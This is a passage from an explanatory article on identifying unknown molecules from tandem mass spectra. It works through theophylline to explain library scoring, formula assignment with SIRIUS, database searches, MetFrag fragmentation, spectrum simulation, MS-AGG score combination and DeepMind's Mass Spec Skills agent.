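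Close isomers can match a spectrum equally well even when it has many fragments. Hecht and colleagues show an unknown that scored 0.96 against both leucine and isoleucine, two amino acids with the same formula. Isoleucine had 17 paired peaks and leucine only 12, but the time the unknown took to pass through the column matched only leucine. These were chemically modified amino acids measured by gas chromatography, so their spectra are of a different kind from theophylline's, but the same problem occurs in tandem mass spectrometry. Theophylline's isomer paraxanthine, for example, also produces a main fragment at 124.0505.

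A chemist should therefore look at the second-best match as well as the best. If theophylline scores 0.96 and paraxanthine 0.95, the search has narrowed the answer to those two compounds, but the scores are too close to tell which is right.

### Why a true match can score low

Two spectra of the same compound differ most often because they were measured at different collision energies. Higher collision energy generally breaks ions more extensively, as *FraGNNet* (2024) explains. The main fragment's peak then shrinks, while the peaks of the smaller fragments it breaks into grow.

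In the worked example, suppose the library's spectrum of theophylline came from harder collisions and had intensities of 0.25, 1.00 and 0.64 for the same three fragments. All the peaks still pair up, but the plain cosine drops from 0.98 to **0.49**. Taking the square roots of the intensities first gives 0.77. A laboratory that required a score of 0.7 would therefore reject the correct answer with the plain cosine but accept it with the square-root version. No single cutoff suits every experiment, and *Good practices* makes the same point about default thresholds.

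A spectrum also depends on the type of instrument, because different designs apply the energy differently and may not detect light fragments equally well. To account for this, libraries include several spectra of the same compound. *MetaSci Tandem Mass Spectrometry Library* (Kurfman, Kertesz and Cahill, 2026) describes measurements of 192 pure compounds on two types of instrument, at six collision energies on each. MassBank also encourages its contributors to vary the energy. A compound with only one library spectrum is easier to miss, so the number of spectra per compound matters as well as the number of compounds.

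Poor calibration can push peaks outside the tolerance, and fragments from another molecule can add unpaired peaks. *PyCompound* lists library coverage, measurement conditions, cleaning and search settings among the factors that affect a match. "No match found" in an agent's report means much less if the reader doesn't know which libraries the agent searched or what score it required.

### When nothing matches

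An agent can try a few quick checks before it stops searching the libraries. It can try another adduct, compare spectra from a wider range of collision energies, or use modified cosine to look for structurally related molecules. If the unknown were theophylline, a strong match to caffeine wouldn't identify it, but would be a good reason to consider molecules with a similar ring system. Mass Spec Skills may or may not run these checks.

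If there is still no usable library spectrum, the agent moves on to the molecular formula and the structures that fit the fragments, according to EconoTimes. For theophylline, this means finding which combinations of atoms could have the mass of the precursor at 181.0720.

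## From the mass of the molecule to a list of candidate structures

A molecular formula narrows the search from every recorded molecule to those made of the same atoms in the same numbers. SIRIUS, a program from the University of Jena, is a good example of how software finds a formula because its developers have published the method in detail, though it isn't known to be part of Mass Spec Skills.

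### Listing the formulas that fit

The software first subtracts the mass of the adduct. For protonated theophylline, this gives 181.0720 − 1.0073 = 180.0647, the mass of the neutral molecule. If the ion had gained sodium instead, the calculation would be 181.0720 − 22.9892 = 158.0828, and the software would list a different set of formulas.

It then looks for whole numbers of atoms whose masses add up to the right total:

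12.0000c + 1.0078h + 14.0031n + 15.9949o + 30.9738p + 31.9721s ≈ 180.0647

The letters stand for the numbers of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulfur atoms. With a tolerance of 5 ppm, the sum can be off by at most 0.0009. Several combinations fall within this limit, including some that are chemically implausible.

The simplest chemical filter counts the rings and double bonds that a formula implies:

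rings and double bonds = c − h/2 + (n + p)/2 + 1

Oxygen and sulfur don't affect the result because they normally form two bonds. An ordinary neutral molecule gives a whole number, zero or higher. Theophylline gives 7 − 4 + 2 + 1 = 6, for its two rings and four double bonds. A negative result means the formula has more hydrogen than the other atoms can hold, and a result ending in .5 means it has an unpaired electron.

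| Formula | Mass | Gap from 180.0647 | Rings and double bonds | Result at 5 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C7H8N4O2 | 180.0647 | 0.0 ppm | 6 | kept |
| C7H16OS2 | 180.0643 | 2.6 ppm | 0 | kept |
| C3H11N5O2P | 180.0650 | 1.7 ppm | 1.5 | unpaired electron |
| CH14N3O5S | 180.0654 | 3.8 ppm | −3.5 | too much hydrogen |
| C6H12O6 (glucose) | 180.0634 | 7.4 ppm | 1 | outside the tolerance |

Only the first two formulas contain carbon, pass the filter and lie within 5 ppm. A 10 ppm tolerance would also include glucose and a phosphorus compound, C5H13N2O3P.

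Stricter filters also limit the ratios between elements, but they can discard real molecules. Böcker and Dührkop (2016), in *Fragmentation trees reloaded*, checked 4,051 known compounds against a popular set called the Seven Golden Rules and found that 1.6% (about 65) broke them. The rules would have removed the correct formulas for those compounds before ranking. Their program, SIRIUS 3, applies only the ring and double bond filter and uses scoring to rank the formulas that pass.

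The choice of elements can cause the same problem. Carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulfur cover most natural products, but many drugs and pesticides contain chlorine, bromine or fluorine. Chlorine and bromine are easy to notice because each has a common heavier isotope. Fluorine has only one stable isotope, so the full scan does not reveal it. When Böcker and Dührkop tested SIRIUS, they specified in advance which of these elements might be present, and they warn that the results may be too optimistic for the 344 compounds with fluorine.

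Theophylline is an easy case because it is light. The number of possible formulas rises steeply with mass, and above about 400 daltons most precursors fit many formulas even on an accurate instrument. Choosing the formula closest in mass is then unreliable. When Böcker and Dührkop did this, they got the right formula for only 14.6% of their compounds.

### Evidence from isotopes

The two remaining formulas for the example have very different isotope peaks. About 4% of sulfur atoms are sulfur-34, which is two mass units heavier than the most common isotope. C7H16OS2 has two sulfur atoms, so it should have a peak two units above the main one and about 9% as tall. Theophylline's peak at that position is less than 1% of the main peak's height. If the full scan has no peak there, C7H16OS2 is very unlikely.

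Isotope peaks are less useful for telling glucose from theophylline. The carbon-13 peak should be about 6.5% as tall as the main peak for glucose and 7.6% for theophylline, and a weak or noisy signal could easily hide that difference.

*Molecular Formula Identification with SIRIUS* (Dührkop, Scheubert and Böcker, 2013) describes how an earlier version of SIRIUS scored these patterns. For each candidate formula, the program calculated the expected isotope peaks, then estimated how likely the measured differences in mass and height would be if the formula were correct. It allowed larger errors for small peaks and ignored those below 2% of the signal. It multiplied the isotope score by five before adding the fragment score, because its developers considered isotopes the more reliable evidence.

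### How a fragment rules out glucose

A fragment can contain only atoms from its precursor, so a candidate is probably wrong if no combination of its atoms matches the fragment's mass.

Theophylline's main fragment has an m/z of 124.0505, which fits C5H6N3O. The protonated molecule, C7H9N4O2, contains all of those atoms. Glucose contains only carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, and the closest fragment formula its atoms allow is C3H8O5, at m/z 124.0366. That is 112 ppm away, far more than any reasonable measurement error. The fragment therefore rules out glucose even if the precursor's mass was too imprecise to do so.

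It counts against the sulfur compound almost as strongly. The closest fragment formula that the atoms of C7H16OS2 can form is C4H12S2, at 124.0375, which is 105 ppm away. Even a fragment tolerance of 0.01 daltons would exclude both formulas.

A strict version of the rule discards a formula if it fails to explain even one peak. The review *Computational mass spectrometry for small molecules* points out that noise makes this risky. One noise peak at a mass that fits nothing would eliminate every formula, including the right one. The review describes a partial remedy from Konishi and coworkers, who used only light fragments, for example those below 200 daltons, whose mass fits a single formula. Theophylline's main fragment would qualify. Another remedy is to let the program treat a peak as noise but apply a penalty each time it does.

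### Fragmentation trees

SIRIUS takes this second approach. For each candidate formula, it builds a fragmentation tree, a diagram of how the precursor could have broken down in steps. The precursor's formula is at the root. Every other point is a fragment's formula, and each line is a loss, the atoms that broke away. SIRIUS treats peaks that don't appear in the tree as noise.

To build a tree for C7H9N4O2, SIRIUS first lists the possible formulas for every fragment peak. Within 10 ppm, each of theophylline's three fragments has only one. SIRIUS then draws an arrow from each formula to every smaller one it could contain. This gives six arrows, because the precursor could lead directly to all three fragments, the fragment at 124.0505 to the two lighter ones, and the fragment at 96.0556 to the one at 69.0447.

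A tree allows each fragment only one parent. The fragment at 124.0505 can come only from the precursor, the next has two possible parents and the lightest has three, so there are 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 trees that explain every peak. The most plausible one is a chain:

C7H9N4O2 → C5H6N3O → C4H6N3 → C3H5N2

The losses are C2H3NO (methyl isocyanate), CO (carbon monoxide) and HCN (hydrogen cyanide), all small, stable molecules. If the lightest fragment came directly from the one at 124.0505, the loss would be C2HNO, which is much less familiar, so SIRIUS would normally choose the chain.

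SIRIUS 3 chooses among trees with Bayes' rule:

P(tree | spectrum) ∝ P(tree) × P(spectrum | tree)

P(tree) is the probability of the tree before the program uses the spectrum. It depends largely on how common the losses are, which the developers estimated from spectra of known compounds. Earlier versions used a list of common losses compiled by experts. P(spectrum | tree) is the probability of the measured peaks if the tree is right. It falls when a fragment's measured mass is far from the calculated one, or when the tree leaves a tall peak unexplained.

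The program repeats this for every candidate formula and ranks the formulas by their best trees. With either glucose's formula or C7H16OS2 at the root, none of theophylline's three fragments has an explanation within 10 ppm, so the tree has no branches.

Real spectra have more peaks, and each peak may fit many formulas. Finding the best tree is then computationally hard because the program must choose at most one formula per peak and one parent per fragment, all at once. SIRIUS solves this problem exactly with integer linear programming, a standard method for optimising yes-or-no choices. It also corrects for calibration errors. If the measured masses of a candidate's fragments are all slightly too high, it shifts them to fit and computes the tree again.

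A good tree does not prove that the molecule broke apart that way. Böcker and Dührkop cite an earlier test in which mass spectrometry experts reviewed 808 losses in 79 computed trees and judged more than 78% of them correct. Those judgments were opinions, because the actual sequence of reactions is practically impossible to observe. This matters less for finding a formula, since a tree with one wrong arrow can still have the right formula at its root.

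### How often the formula is right

In Böcker and Dührkop's main test, SIRIUS 3 ranked the correct formula first for 76.0% of compounds using fragments alone, compared with 31.1% for the previous version. Most of the gain came from the new scoring.

They also tried a shortcut that many chemists use, which is to consider only formulas in PubChem and take the one with the closest mass. The shortcut put the right formula first for 17.1% of compounds, barely better than the 14.6% for closest mass alone. But it put the right formula in the top five for 59.8%, compared with 31.3% without PubChem.

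Formulas are harder to assign in samples from nature than for reference compounds. *Distinguishing the molecular diversity, nutrient content, and energetic potential of exometabolomes* examined substances that corals and seaweeds release into the water. It used SIRIUS with ZODIAC, an add-on that re-ranks formulas by considering all the compounds in a sample together. The researchers could not confidently assign a formula to 635 of 1,667 signals (38%) and left them out of the analysis of elements. They set a high standard, requiring a tree to explain more than four fragments and over 80% of the signal, so theophylline's three fragments would not have been enough.

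In a 2012 contest, Dührkop and colleagues analysed 14 unknowns. For one of them, they mistook the sodium adduct at m/z 363.1079 for the protonated molecule and got the formula C18H18O8. The protonated molecule was at m/z 341.1260, which is 21.9819 lower, and its neutral formula was C17H16N4O4. Even with the right precursor, SIRIUS ranked the correct formula only 18th, because nearly every peak was about 6 ppm off.

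In another case the precursor peak was so tall that the program treated all the fragments as noise. When the team set the precursor's intensity to zero, the correct formula rose from eighth place to first. An agent could make the same correction if it noticed that the tree was empty.

SIRIUS has improved since then, but users still have to choose the adducts. The coral and seaweed study allowed all of them. *Untargeted Metabolomics and Targeted Phytohormone Profiling of Sweet Aloes (Euphorbia neriifolia)*, a study of a medicinal plant from Guyana, allowed only protonated molecules, with a 5 ppm tolerance. Allowing only protonated molecules keeps the list short, but any sodium adduct in the data would get a wrong formula or none.

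### Searching a database by formula or by mass

Once the agent has a formula, it can search a structure database for every entry with C7H8N4O2. It can instead skip the formula and search for every entry with a mass between 180.0638 and 180.0656.

A formula search returns fewer wrong candidates, but it misses the right molecule if the formula is wrong. A mass search would return theophylline even if the agent had wrongly chosen the sulfur formula, and it also returns molecules with elements nobody had considered. A reasonable compromise is to search with the top few formulas, which in Böcker and Dührkop's test would have included the right one more often than the first choice alone.

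Developers of machine-learning methods often use the mass search. In *MSAlign*, Krzakala, Melo and colleagues (2026) define a spectrum's candidates as all molecules whose mass lies within a set distance of the target's. They consider it reasonable to assume that the neutral mass is known, and call finding it "a well-managed task". That assumption is probably fair for clean data, but when the neutral mass is wrong, as with the sodium mistake in the 2012 contest, the correct molecule never enters the list.

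Their model also gives candidates extra credit for a close mass:

mass score = exp(−e² / 2σ²)

Here e is the gap in ppm between the measured and calculated masses, and σ sets how quickly the score falls as that gap grows. The model uses values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 ppm for σ, which are very strict for an ordinary instrument. If the measurement is off by 3 ppm, the correct molecule scores only 0.011 even at the most lenient setting. The score can therefore work well on a benchmark with clean masses but be much less useful on a laboratory's raw data.

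### Merging records of the same molecule

Database searches often return the same molecule several times. For example, theophylline has a hydrogen that can be on either of two nitrogen atoms, and suppliers may draw it on different ones. A formula search can also return copies in which deuterium replaces some of the hydrogen, which chemists use as internal standards. These copies weigh more than ordinary theophylline, so checking the exact mass removes them.

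Software can merge most of the remaining duplicates by matching the first block of their InChIKeys, which is the same for both drawings of theophylline. This also merges stereoisomers, which differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space. Without this step, a molecule with 16 stereoisomers could fill the top 16 places.

Merging can hide differences that matter in biology. Glucose, mannose and galactose are stereoisomers, so in their usual ring forms they have the same first block and would become one candidate. A careful report would keep the names of the merged records and include a note that the spectrum doesn't distinguish them. Otherwise a reader may take "glucose" as a firm identification when the evidence supports only a group of sugars.

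Theophylline has no stereoisomers, and merging leaves theobromine and paraxanthine as separate candidates.

### How many structures share a formula

A common formula can return hundreds or even thousands of structures from PubChem. For example, theophylline has the formula C7H8N4O2 and consists of xanthine, a compound with two fused rings, plus two methyl groups. Xanthine has four nitrogen atoms that can carry a methyl group, so two methyl groups can be placed on them in six ways. Theophylline, theobromine and paraxanthine are three of the six. Replacing the two methyl groups with a single ethyl group gives more isomers, as does moving a methyl group to a carbon or an oxygen. Other molecules with the same formula have quite different rings.

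Chemists made many of these structures while looking for drugs, but the formula alone gives no reason to prefer theophylline to any of them.

### PubChem and smaller databases

PubChem belongs to the US National Institutes of Health and combines records from suppliers, patents, journals and other databases. It also has over 270 million biological test results, according to *PubChem Database*, a skills.sh page describing a skill for searching PubChem. Users can search by name, formula or structure.

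Google DeepMind's skill *PubChem Database* (2026) shows one way an Antigravity agent could run such a search. It directs the agent to a Python script that queries PubChem in line with the site's terms of service and extracts the results from the reply. The first time the agent uses the skill in a workspace, it must also tell the user to check those terms.

Smaller databases cover particular kinds of molecule. The Human Metabolome Database (HMDB) collects compounds found in the human body, including many from food and drugs. ChEBI covers molecules of biological interest, and DrugBank covers medicines. An agent can also combine databases with a skill listed by Scripps AI Enablement, which matches compound records across more than 20 of them, including these three, PubChem and ChEMBL. The same list has a skill for ZINC, a virtual collection of 1.4 billion compounds, about half of which are for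 sale. Many of the rest may never have physically existed, so ZINC would be a poor first choice for a blood sample.

The best evidence that Mass Spec Skills searches PubChem is that, according to EconoTimes, the developers confirmed that every compound in DeepMind's accuracy test had a PubChem entry. They would have had little reason to check this unless the agent could find answers in PubChem. This doesn't show that the agent searches only PubChem, or that it searches there first.

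### Choosing between a large database and a small one

A large database is more likely to include the right molecule, but it also includes more wrong ones that may fit the fragments just as well. The chance of a correct answer is roughly the chance that the right molecule is in the list, multiplied by the chance of ranking it first if it is in the list.

Suppose, using invented figures, that PubChem contains 98% of the molecules in a blood sample and the software ranks the right candidate first for 20% of those. It then identifies about 20% of the sample's molecules correctly. A metabolite database might contain only 60% of them, but with far fewer wrong candidates to rule out, the software might rank the right one first 70% of the time, which gives 42%. For a little-studied fungus, PubChem could easily be the better choice. If it contains 70% of the fungus's molecules and the metabolite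 database contains 10%, the same ranking rates give 14% correct answers with PubChem and 7% with the metabolite database.

Böcker and Dührkop found a similar effect with formulas. Limiting SIRIUS 3 to formulas in PubChem made little difference for compounds up to 600 daltons but helped with heavier ones, which have very many possible formulas. Their test compounds all came from collections of known substances, so the experiment shows the benefits of a restricted list better than its drawbacks.

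Searching the small metabolite database and PubChem together is safer than the common strategy of moving to PubChem only if nothing in the small database fits. A metabolite database nearly always returns something for a common formula, so it is hard to decide that nothing fits, and software that stops there may report the best of several wrong answers. If the software searches both and marks the structures that also appear in the small database, the chemist can see whether an obscure compound explains the fragments better than a familiar one.

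The agent may also need to remove irrelevant records. In the demonstration of Google's drug-design skills, it collected thousands of compounds in minutes, discarded irrelevant ones such as solvents, and reported where the data came from, according to *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시*. The same record-keeping would be valuable here, since a chemist can't otherwise tell whether the right structure was missing from the database or the agent discarded it.

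### Why well-known compounds rise to the top

Another way to sort a long list is to count how many papers or patents mention each structure. Some identification programs, including MetFrag, can add these counts to the score from the fragments.

This often works because chemists mostly encounter compounds that others have encountered before. Theophylline was a standard asthma drug for decades and appears in many papers, while most of the other structures with its formula appear in few or none. If the fragments fit 50 candidates about equally well, the well-known one is a sensible first guess.

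The same count can override good evidence. Suppose the unknown is 1,9-dimethylxanthine, a rare isomer of theophylline. In this invented example, the rare isomer has a fragment score of 0.80 and 10 papers, while theophylline has a score of 0.60 and 30,000 papers. A program might put the paper counts on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, which gives the rare isomer 0.23 and theophylline 1.00. If it then adds each molecule's two scores, theophylline ranks first by 1.60 to 1.03, although the rare isomer matches the spectrum better.

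Even among common compounds, the one with more papers may be less likely to be in a particular sample. The liver converts most caffeine to paraxanthine and only a little to theophylline, so paraxanthine is the better guess in a coffee drinker's urine, even though there are more papers on theophylline. Patent counts have a similar weakness, because a compound can appear in dozens of patents without ever occurring in nature.

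Tests on reference compounds tend to overstate how well this kind of ranking works, because suppliers mainly sell substances that people already study. A newly discovered plant compound would have few papers or none, so ranking by paper count would always move it down the list.

Gemini may have the same bias even if no program counts papers, because theophylline appears far more often in the model's training text than its rare isomers do. The chemist can check for this by asking the agent to rank the candidates using the fragments alone, and then again using all the available information about the sample. If the order changes, the second ranking depends on background knowledge.

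### Three candidates for the example

For the ion at m/z 181.0720, suppose the agent searches PubChem for C7H8N4O2, merges the duplicates and marks the structures that also appear in a metabolite database. The three dimethylxanthines that occur in food or the human body are the obvious ones to examine first:

| Candidate | Nitrogen atoms with a methyl group | Where it occurs | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|
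| theophylline | 1 and 3 | tea, asthma medicine | `CN1C2=C(C(=O)N(C1=O)C)NC=N2` |
| paraxanthine | 1 and 7 | the body, after caffeine | `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2)C` |
| theobromine | 3 and 7 | cocoa, tea | `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)NC(=O)N2C` |

Knowing that the sample is a tea extract makes paraxanthine less likely, but it doesn't identify the molecule as theophylline, because tea usually contains more theobromine. The three are isomers, so the fragments are the only evidence in the spectrum that could distinguish them.

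## Checking candidates against the measured fragments

A candidate with the right formula must also match the measured fragments. The usual test is to work out which pieces the structure could break into and check whether the instrument measured them. Unlike the other launch coverage, 网易's *97%的识别准确率，DeepMind让AI从质谱碎片中识别未知分子* (2026) lists the programs that Mass Spec Skills runs. Two of them, MetFrag and MAGMa, perform this test. The others are matchms for cleaning spectra, GNPS and MoNA for library searches, SIRIUS for formulas, PubChem for candidates and RDKit for final checks.

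MetFrag, a program from the Leibniz Institute of Plant Biochemistry in Halle, is worth following in detail because its developers have published how it works.

### Breaking a molecule on paper

Some fragmentation programs rely on rules, which are reactions that chemists have seen in earlier spectra. Even the best commercial rule sets cover only a tiny part of the reactions needed, according to *Computational mass spectrometry for small molecules*, and a rule learned from old compounds may not apply to a new one. Combinatorial fragmenters such as MetFrag avoid this problem by trying to cut the molecule everywhere.

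The program treats the molecule as a graph, in which atoms are points and bonds are the lines between them. It then works roughly like this:

1. It cuts a bond. A bond outside a ring gives two pieces. A bond in a ring only opens the ring, so releasing a piece takes a second cut.
2. It cuts each piece again, up to a set number of cuts.
3. It adds up the atomic masses in each piece and adds a proton, or whatever the adduct is.
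4. It allows for hydrogen atoms that moved during the break, by adding or subtracting 1.0078 daltons for each one.
5. It matches the resulting masses to the measured peaks, within the mass tolerance.

The limit on cuts is necessary because the number of combinations grows quickly. Theophylline's 14 bonds form 91 pairs but 364 sets of three. *MassGenie* describes FragGenie, a program modelled on MetFrag, and reports that repeatedly breaking every bond soon produces too many fragments. FragGenie's developers used measured spectra from MoNA to tune it and keep the number down.

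Chemists number the ring atoms of theophylline from 1 to 9. Nitrogen 1 sits between carbons 2 and 6, each of which has a double bond to an oxygen. If the program cuts the bonds between nitrogen 1 and carbon 6 and between carbon 2 and nitrogen 3, it releases methyl isocyanate (nitrogen 1 with its methyl group and carbon 2 with its oxygen), which has a mass of 57.0215. The rest of the molecule is C5H5N3O, and with the extra proton its m/z is 124.0505, which matches the main fragment without any hydrogen having to move.

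### How MetFrag scores a candidate

*In silico fragmentation for computer assisted identification of metabolite mass spectra* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010) introduced MetFrag, a program that finds candidates by precursor mass and ranks them by how well their computed fragments match the measured ones. In the paper's evaluation, MetFrag ranked most of the correct compounds in the top three. The candidates came from KEGG, a database of metabolic compounds far smaller than PubChem, so fewer wrong candidates could outrank the correct one.

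The later version of MetFrag gives a candidate this fragment score:

score = Σ (mᵅ × Iᵝ) / Eᵞ

The sum covers the peaks that match a piece of the candidate. For each peak, m is the relative mass, I is the relative intensity and E is the total energy needed to break the bonds and release the matching piece. If several pieces match the same peak, only the one with the best value counts. The developers fitted the exponents to spectra of known compounds and got about 1.8 for mass, 0.6 for intensity and 0.5 for energy.

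Tall peaks and heavy fragments therefore add more to the score. Heavy fragments count for more because fewer pieces of a wrong structure will match them by chance. Dividing by the energy needed to break the bonds favours explanations that break few bonds, or weak ones. Breaking a carbon-oxygen double bond, for example, takes more than twice as much energy as breaking a carbon-nitrogen single bond.

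The penalty is fairly mild. With an exponent of about 0.5, a peak that requires breaking three equally strong bonds scores about 82% of what it would with two.

The formula also doesn't penalize a structure when peaks it ought to produce are missing from the spectrum, because MetFrag doesn't predict which of the possible pieces will form.

### Testing the three candidates

The table shows the fewest bonds that must break in each of the three dimethylxanthines to explain each fragment, with no hydrogens moved unless noted.

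| Fragment m/z | Theophylline | Paraxanthine | Theobromine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124.0505 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 96.0556 | 2 | 2 | 3, and one hydrogen must move |
| 69.0447 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Theobromine has no methyl group on nitrogen 1, but it has one on nitrogen 3, which is also next to carbon 2 and its oxygen. A program can cut nitrogen 3 and carbon 2 out of the ring instead, which also gives methyl isocyanate and a fragment at 124.0505. Both explanations break two carbon-nitrogen single bonds, so if the program uses one energy for all such bonds, theobromine and theophylline get the same score for the main fragment.

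A chemist would consider one of the two explanations more likely, because rings like these tend to split by a retro-Diels–Alder reaction, in which two bonds break together and leave two stable molecules. Each of these bonds is one step away from the carbon–carbon double bond that the two rings share. In all three candidates, they are the bond between nitrogen 1 and carbon 6 and the bond between carbon 2 and nitrogen 3, so nitrogen 1 and carbon 2 leave together.

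The molecule that then breaks off depends on what is attached to nitrogen 1. In theophylline and paraxanthine, this nitrogen carries a methyl group, so the ion loses methyl isocyanate and the main fragment appears at 124.0505. In theobromine, it carries only a hydrogen, so the ion loses isocyanic acid (HNCO, mass 43.0058) and the main fragment appears at 138.0662.

The example spectrum has its main fragment at 124.0505 and nothing at 138.0662, which is good evidence against theobromine. MetFrag misses most of this evidence. It would still rank theobromine slightly below the other two, but only because producing the smaller fragment at 96.0556 from theobromine takes an extra cut. If the user allowed at most two cuts, MetFrag couldn't match that fragment to theobromine.

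Training the program on which pieces usually form can improve on this. *Improving MetFrag with statistical learning of fragment annotations* keeps the bond cutting but adds statistics from known spectra on which substructures tend to go with which peaks. According to *Taxonomically Informed Scoring Enhances Confidence in Natural Products Annotation*, MS-Finder, another combinatorial program, bases its scores on bond energies, mass accuracy, links between fragments and rules for how hydrogens rearrange.

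### Simulating the whole spectrum

Other programs predict the height of each peak as well as its mass. The user supplies a candidate structure and an adduct, and the program returns a predicted spectrum. Software can then compare this spectrum with the measured one using the cosine or entropy score, as it would a library spectrum.

CFM-ID is the best-known older program of this kind. It models fragmentation as a series of random steps, and at each step an ion either stays whole or breaks into one of its possible fragments, with probabilities estimated from spectra of known compounds. It returns three spectra, one each for low, medium and high collision energy.

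ICEBERG is newer and uses two neural networks. The first predicts which pieces are most likely to form, which avoids listing every possible cut, and the second predicts how tall each piece's peak will be. ICEBERG can take the collision energy as an input, so the simulated spectrum can match the conditions of the experiment.

A simulation can use the missing peak that MetFrag ignores. Suppose a program predicts these spectra for two of the candidates, and compare them with the unknown spectrum from the earlier library search. **All the intensities are invented:**

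| Fragment m/z | Unknown | Simulated theophylline | Simulated theobromine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138.0662 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 124.0505 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 110.0713 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 96.0556 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 69.0447 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 |

The cosine similarity is 0.99 for theophylline and 0.04 for theobromine. Theobromine's simulated spectrum has a small peak at 124.0505, but its score is low because its tall peak at 138.0662 has no match in the unknown's spectrum.

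This only works if the predicted peak heights are roughly right. A program learns the probabilities from training spectra, so it is likely to do better on molecules like those it has seen. A test that includes the training molecules will therefore overstate how well it does on new ones. *MS-AGG* (Wang, Chen and Hassoun, 2026) compared several identification methods but left ICEBERG out of the tests on one of its two datasets because ICEBERG's training structures matched 36.6% of the correct answers.

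### Predicting features from the spectrum

CSI:FingerID, which is part of SIRIUS, starts from the measured spectrum and its fragmentation tree rather than a candidate. It predicts a molecular fingerprint, which is a long list of structural features with the probability that the unknown molecule has each one. A feature might be a ring with two nitrogens or a methyl group on a nitrogen.

A candidate's fingerprint is easy to calculate because its structure is known. The program then ranks the candidates by how closely their fingerprints match the predicted one. *Taxonomically Informed Scoring* used a version of SIRIUS that drew candidates from a database of 73 million structures.

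A common measure of agreement between two fingerprints is the Tanimoto similarity, the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. If the predicted fingerprint has 50 features, the candidate's has 48 and they share 42, the similarity is 42 / (50 + 48 − 42) = 0.75. CSI:FingerID uses a more elaborate score that accounts for how reliably it can predict each feature.

For the three dimethylxanthines, one useful feature would be a methyl group on a nitrogen between two carbon–oxygen double bonds, which theophylline and paraxanthine have but theobromine doesn't. A methyl group on a nitrogen of the five-membered ring would separate theophylline from paraxanthine, but the program can only predict that feature if it affects the spectrum.

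| Kind of check | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Bond breaking (MetFrag, MAGMa) | candidate structure and measured peaks | the peaks it can explain, a piece for each, and a score |
| Spectrum simulation (CFM-ID, ICEBERG) | candidate structure and adduct, sometimes the collision energy | an artificial spectrum to compare with the measured one |
| Feature prediction (CSI:FingerID) | measured spectrum and fragmentation tree | the probability of each structural feature |

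网易 mentions SIRIUS only for finding formulas and doesn't mention a simulation program, so bond breaking is the only one of these three checks that the agent is reported to use. Bond breaking gives the explanations that are easiest for a chemist to read, because each peak comes with a drawing of a piece of the molecule, but it makes the least use of peak heights.

### Combining several scores

Methods often give different results for the same spectrum, so it makes sense to combine them, but it is hard to decide how much to trust each one.

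Wang and colleagues trained a program, MS-AGG, to combine the scores from three existing methods without changing the methods themselves. ICEBERG simulates spectra, and FLARE matches individual peaks to parts of a molecule. JESTR converts spectra and structures into lists of numbers that should be similar when they belong to the same molecule.

It uses 16 other measurements. Four compare each candidate with fingerprints predicted from the spectrum. The rest use libraries of known compounds, for example by checking whether molecules that resemble the candidate have spectra that resemble the unknown's. The unknown molecule doesn't need to be in the libraries for this to work, and the team made sure it wasn't.

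The training compared candidates for the same spectrum with one another, which is closer to the real task than judging each candidate separately. Wang and colleagues tried four kinds of ranking model. For each test they chose one on spectra they had held back from training, and these are the results for the chosen models. The figures are the percentage of spectra for which the right structure came first:

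| Dataset and candidates | Best single method | MS-AGG |
|---|---|---|
| MassSpecGym, similar mass | 46.2 (ICEBERG) | 52.5 |
| MassSpecGym, same formula | 35.9 (ICEBERG) | 47.0 |
| MassSpecGym, computer-generated structures with the same formula | 42.7 (ICEBERG) | 46.0 |
| Spectraverse, same formula, from PubChem | 18.7 (FLARE) | 41.7 |
| Spectraverse, computer-generated structures with the same formula | 13.8 (FLARE) | 39.9 |

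The MassSpecGym lists had at most 256 candidates per spectrum, while the PubChem lists for Spectraverse had up to 32,280. The gains on Spectraverse look larger partly because ICEBERG was absent, so the best single method was much weaker.

Wang and colleagues included computer-generated candidates because the molecules in a database can differ systematically from those that chemists have measured. A ranking program could therefore score well by favouring candidates that look like typical laboratory compounds. On MassSpecGym, the improvement over ICEBERG shrank from 11 percentage points with database candidates to about 3 with generated ones. Some of the larger gain may come from recognising typical compounds, although a model that the selection step didn't pick gained 7 points on the generated candidates, the team's best result there.

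Simple ways of combining the scores did badly. In the same-formula test on MassSpecGym, averaging all 19 scores put the right structure first for 30.4% of spectra, worse than ICEBERG alone. Averaging only the three main methods gave about 37%, barely better than ICEBERG. Adding up ranking points, as in some elections, gave 21.0%. The weaker scores helped only after MS-AGG had learned how much weight to give them.

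MS-AGG sometimes ranked the correct structure first even though no individual method favoured it. For one spectrum with 249 candidates, FLARE, ICEBERG and JESTR ranked the correct structure 155th, 110th and 96th, but MS-AGG ranked it first. Such cases were uncommon. In the same-formula test, there were 426 spectra, or 2.4% of the total, for which MS-AGG ranked the correct structure first and none of its 19 inputs did. Much more often, for 21.3% of spectra, at least one input ranked the correct structure first and MS-AGG did not.

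The correct molecule was always among the candidates in these tests, and in the same-formula tests the formula was also treated as known. Wang and colleagues also found that each score's usefulness varied between the two datasets, so a laboratory with different samples would probably need to retrain the model.

They suggest that agents could use such a program as a skill for combining the results of other tools. Mass Spec Skills isn't reported to include one, so Gemini presumably weighs the results itself. Averaging gave poor results, so an agent that weighted every program equally could easily do worse than its best program.

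Requiring the tools to agree is a more conservative approach. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system, MetaboAnnotate, that combines SIRIUS, FLARE and JESTR by fixed rules. Accepting only answers the tools agreed on reduced its false identifications but left more spectra without an answer.

### A wrong structure that explains 97.7% of the signal

网易 describes an example from DeepMind's announcement that shows how the agent weighs this evidence. The spectrum was in negative mode, so the precursor had lost a proton. Cleaning reduced the spectrum's 1,761 peaks to 19 main fragments. SIRIUS proposed the formula C20H21ClN6O, with a mass error of −1.5 ppm, and PubChem returned 845 structures with that formula.

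Some of the wrong candidates could explain 14 peaks that made up 97.7% of the total fragment intensity, so they would score very well on coverage alone.

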